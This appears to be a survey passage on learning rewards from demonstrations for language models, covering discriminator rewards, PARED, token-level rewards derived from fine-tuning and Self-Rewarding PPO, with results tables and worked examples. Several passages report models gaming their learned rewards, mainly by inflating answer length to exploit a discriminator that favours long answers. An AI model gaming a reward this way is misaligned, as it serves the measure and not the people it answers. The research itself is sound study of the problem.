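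Such a reward is useful partly because fine-tuning penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything an expert wrote. A small model may then spread its probability over many kinds of answer, including some it writes badly. Training on the discriminator's reward instead penalises the model for writing things an expert wouldn't.

A discriminator can learn to identify who wrote an answer without learning how good the answer is. If the expert begins every answer with "Certainly" and the model never does, a discriminator that checks only the first word is always right, but it also gives a terrible answer the highest score if it starts with "Certainly". Sun and van der Schaar therefore left the expert's answers out of the comparison. They fine-tuned the model on the demonstrations, then trained the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Because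 the two models are closely related, their answers have fewer accidental differences for the discriminator to exploit.

They tested this on requests from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 writing the demonstrations. They used the reward for best-of-n selection among the fine-tuned model's answers. This version of the discriminator did better than two versions that used the demonstrations directly, which supports their worry about authorship. GPT-4 then compared the selected answers with those from two other methods:

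| Selected answers compared with | Harmlessness: won / lost | Helpfulness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model without selection | 68% / 18% | 93% / 3% |
| Selection by a reward model trained on human preferences | 42% / 23% | 32% / 38% |

The reward learned without any preference data was about as useful as one learned from human comparisons. But GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so a reward for sounding like GPT-4 could also have scored well. Comparing two versions of one model doesn't rule this out, since fine-tuning also teaches the expert's style.

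### PARED

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, limited the discriminator's inputs to eight numbers per answer: ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, the shares of five topics in its text, and its length. In their method, PARED, the discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products, so a person can read its weights. It learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own answers, and the log of its output, log D, is the reward for reinforcement learning. PARED alternates between training the model and refitting the discriminator to the model's recent answers, an approach that goes back to a 2016 imitation method by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon.

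The main test used 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote them. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the trained models' answers against those of the starting model, an "instruct" model that its developer had already trained to follow requests. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won, excluding ties. "Direct reward" means maximising the average of the two ratings without a discriminator.

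| Method | Qwen, from the instruct model | Qwen, after fine-tuning | Gemma, from the instruct model | Gemma, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | – | 50.1% | – |
| Direct preference optimisation | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

For Qwen, PARED worked best as a second stage after ordinary fine-tuning, and it improved on fine-tuning alone for both audiences. Its lead over direct preference optimisation is less certain because the margins of error overlap and the two models were not compared directly. For Gemma, the gain over fine-tuning came mostly from the children's answers, and maximising the two ratings worked much better than PARED. Direct preference optimisation was at a disadvantage on Gemma because its rejected answers came from Qwen.

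The ratings also complicate the claim that PARED learns from demonstrations alone, because they come from a larger Gemma model. The demonstrations determine how the reward combines these ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness with topic and length.

When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting the discriminator, the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The cause was easy to diagnose because the discriminator used readable features. Its weights favored longer answers, which had looked more expert-like in the original data. By the end, the discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random answer from the model only about 8% of the time. The model's win rate fell to 58.1%, well below that of fine-tuning alone.

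With refitting, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% without refitting and 84.6% with it. Refitting therefore mattered mainly because the features included length, which the model could exploit.

Another test separated the effect of which model wrote an answer from the effect of the instructions it was given. A discriminator comparing GPT-5.1's demonstrations with a different model's answers ranked the demonstration higher in about 87% of random pairs. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with instructions about the audience and one without, the figure dropped to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the discriminator's earlier success may therefore have come from differences between the two models. The remaining success came from the effect of the instructions, which is closer to what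 the designers wanted it to learn.

During PARED training, the fine-tuned Qwen model's win rate rose even though its distance from the demonstrations, measured on all eight features together, roughly tripled. PARED's gains after fine-tuning therefore didn't come from matching the demonstrations more closely.

### A reward already inside the model

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argued that a separate discriminator is unnecessary because supervised fine-tuning already learns a reward for every token. They proved that it is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning published in 2021. This method learns Q(s, a), the value of adding token a to the text s, counting everything that follows. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of e^Q over all possible tokens. The proof goes as follows:

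1. The model chooses tokens by the softmax formula, so log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).
2. Q is the token's reward plus the value of the text that results, s′. The reward is therefore Q(s, a) − V(s′).
3. Inverse Q-learning maximises the expert's total reward minus V at the start, which is the most that any policy could earn, including a bonus for randomness.
4. Each token's s′ is the next token's s. Adding up the rewards and subtracting V at the start therefore gives the sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the answer, provided V is 0 at the end.
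5. By step 1, this sum is the log probability of the expert's answer, which is exactly what fine-tuning maximises.

Suppose an answer has two tokens with Q values of 2.8 and 0.5, and V is 3 at the start, 1 after the first token and 0 at the end. The rewards are 1.8 and 0.5, which add up to 2.3. Subtracting the starting V of 3 gives −0.7. The log probabilities are −0.2 and −0.5, which also add up to −0.7.

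The proof assumes that later tokens count as much as earlier ones, that adding a token has a predictable result (always true of text), and that there is no extra penalty on the reward. Without a penalty, the reward is not uniquely determined. If V after the first token were 5 and the second token's Q were 4.5, the log probabilities would be the same, but the rewards would be −2.2 and 4.5. Fine-tuning fits the expert equally well in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which token deserved the credit. Li and colleagues also prove that a small error in the policy implies a small error in the reward, but for that result they assume a penalty on the reward that the equivalence leaves out.

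They deal with the ambiguity by dropping the V terms, which doesn't change the best policy, and using log π as the reward. This is a reward for doing what the fine-tuned model already does, much like the cart operator who simply dislikes pressing the other buttons. It also favours short answers, because every token has a log probability of zero or less. They therefore subtract the log probability from a baseline, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

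reward for a token = log π_final − log π_halfway

In the three-token example, suppose the halfway model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the final model gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The first two tokens get a reward of 0 and the third gets ln 4 = 1.39, so the reward picks out the token whose probability changed in the second half of training. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an overtime pay problem, in which they changed a correct multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2 and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. This is a single example, but a reward for the whole answer could not have located the error.

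The researchers fine-tuned four models on 100,000 demonstrations, many of them written by language models, then trained each model further on the same requests using its own token rewards. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of its fine-tuned version on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests. Ties count as half a win, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

| Model | SPIN | One reward per answer | Reward per token | Reward per token, no baseline |
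|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 60.3% | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.4% | 54.6% | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.0% | 49.8% | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.7% | 58.0% | 58.9% | 48.1% |

Without the baseline, training on the reward that follows most directly from the proof made every model worse. The improvement depended on comparing two stages of fine-tuning, and a baseline from the halfway point worked best. A later baseline was too similar to the final model to leave much signal, and an earlier one was too weak to be a useful comparison.

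### Self-Rewarding PPO

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, made a similar comparison, but with the base model as it was before any fine-tuning. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. The reward for a whole answer is

r = log(probability under the fine-tuned model/probability under the base model)

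If fine-tuning raises an answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.08, the reward is ln 4 = 1.39. If it lowers another answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.05, the reward is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

Training on this reward amplifies what the model learned from the demonstrations. Suppose a penalty with β = 0.5 keeps the model near its fine-tuned version. The formula for the best policy in direct preference optimisation implies that complete training would multiply the first answer's probability by 4² = 16 and the second's by 0.5² = 0.25, before rescaling. The fine-tuned model favoured the first answer by 0.08 to 0.05, or 1.6 to 1, and the newly trained model would favour it by about 102 to 1. This helps if fine-tuning moved the model in the right direction but not far enough, and overshoots if experts give the two answers at 1.6 to 1.

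Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 326,000 examples, then ran PPO on requests from a different dataset, without using any answers to those requests. The table shows the average over four benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 21.81 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 29.96 |
| Fine-tuning, six passes | 24.22 |
| Fine-tuning, then SPIN | 28.29 |
| Fine-tuning, then Self-Rewarding PPO | 32.43 |

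Training on the extracted reward improved the model, whereas more imitation made it worse. Self-Rewarding PPO also compares its method on Llama 3 8B with PPO using a public reward model trained on human preferences. Accuracy at following precise instructions was 28% after fine-tuning, 31% with the preference model and 41% with the model's own reward. However, the method used extra requests for training that fine-tuning did not.

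One result doesn't fit the idea that this training only exaggerates the changes made by fine-tuning. After further fine-tuning on 9,000 answers by GPT-4, Mistral scored 35.2% on a mathematics test, below the base model's 37.3%. Exaggerating that change should have lowered the score again, but PPO raised it to 41.4%. Practice on the model's own answers may therefore help in a way that the reward alone doesn't explain.

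Answers also kept getting longer when Zhang and colleagues rewarded each token separately, because nearly every token received some reward. They fixed this by giving the whole reward at the end of the answer. The total reward is the same, so the change affects only how PPO assigns credit, and a long answer can still receive more than a short one. The final Mistral model's win rate in a test of conversation rose from 4.6% to 13.2%, but only from 9.0% to 12.5% after a correction for length. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from longer answers.

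### If the model's answer is better

When Tesauro recorded a backgammon move, he had seen the alternatives and rejected them. The experts in SPIN and PARED never saw the model's answers, so both methods assume that the expert's answer is preferable, just as Samuel assumed that the book move was always best. Zhang and colleagues object that this assumption isn't always true and that relying on it could make a model worse.

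These experiments hardly test that case, because most of the demonstrations came from language models much stronger than the ones being trained. The assumption was therefore probably right most of the time, but it would be less reliable for a leading model learning from ordinary human writers.

Sun and van der Schaar, Li and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues make only a weaker assumption, that fine-tuning improved the model. Even this assumption could fail if the model was already better than its expert, since imitation would make it worse and the reward would then favour the worse behaviour. Zhang and colleagues warn that their reward generalises less well if the demonstrations are poor or fine-tuning has overfitted to them.

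Work from late 2026 mostly keeps treating the expert's answer as the better one and updates the alternatives it is compared with. *GLARE* (2026) trains a discriminator to rank a real continuation of a meeting above several written by the current model, and updates the discriminator as the model improves. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) also trains the reward and the model together, and requires only reference answers, not the expert's reasoning or a program to check the result. Wiliński and colleagues describe another 2026 method, VARL, whose discriminator rewarded length and made training unstable when it scored whole stories. Training was more stable when the discriminator scored summaries, which leave out much of the style.

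Updating the alternatives can stop a model from exploiting an outdated discriminator, but it can't show the model how to improve on the expert. Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the expert's, the best discriminator gives every answer a probability of 0.5, and all answers earn the same reward.
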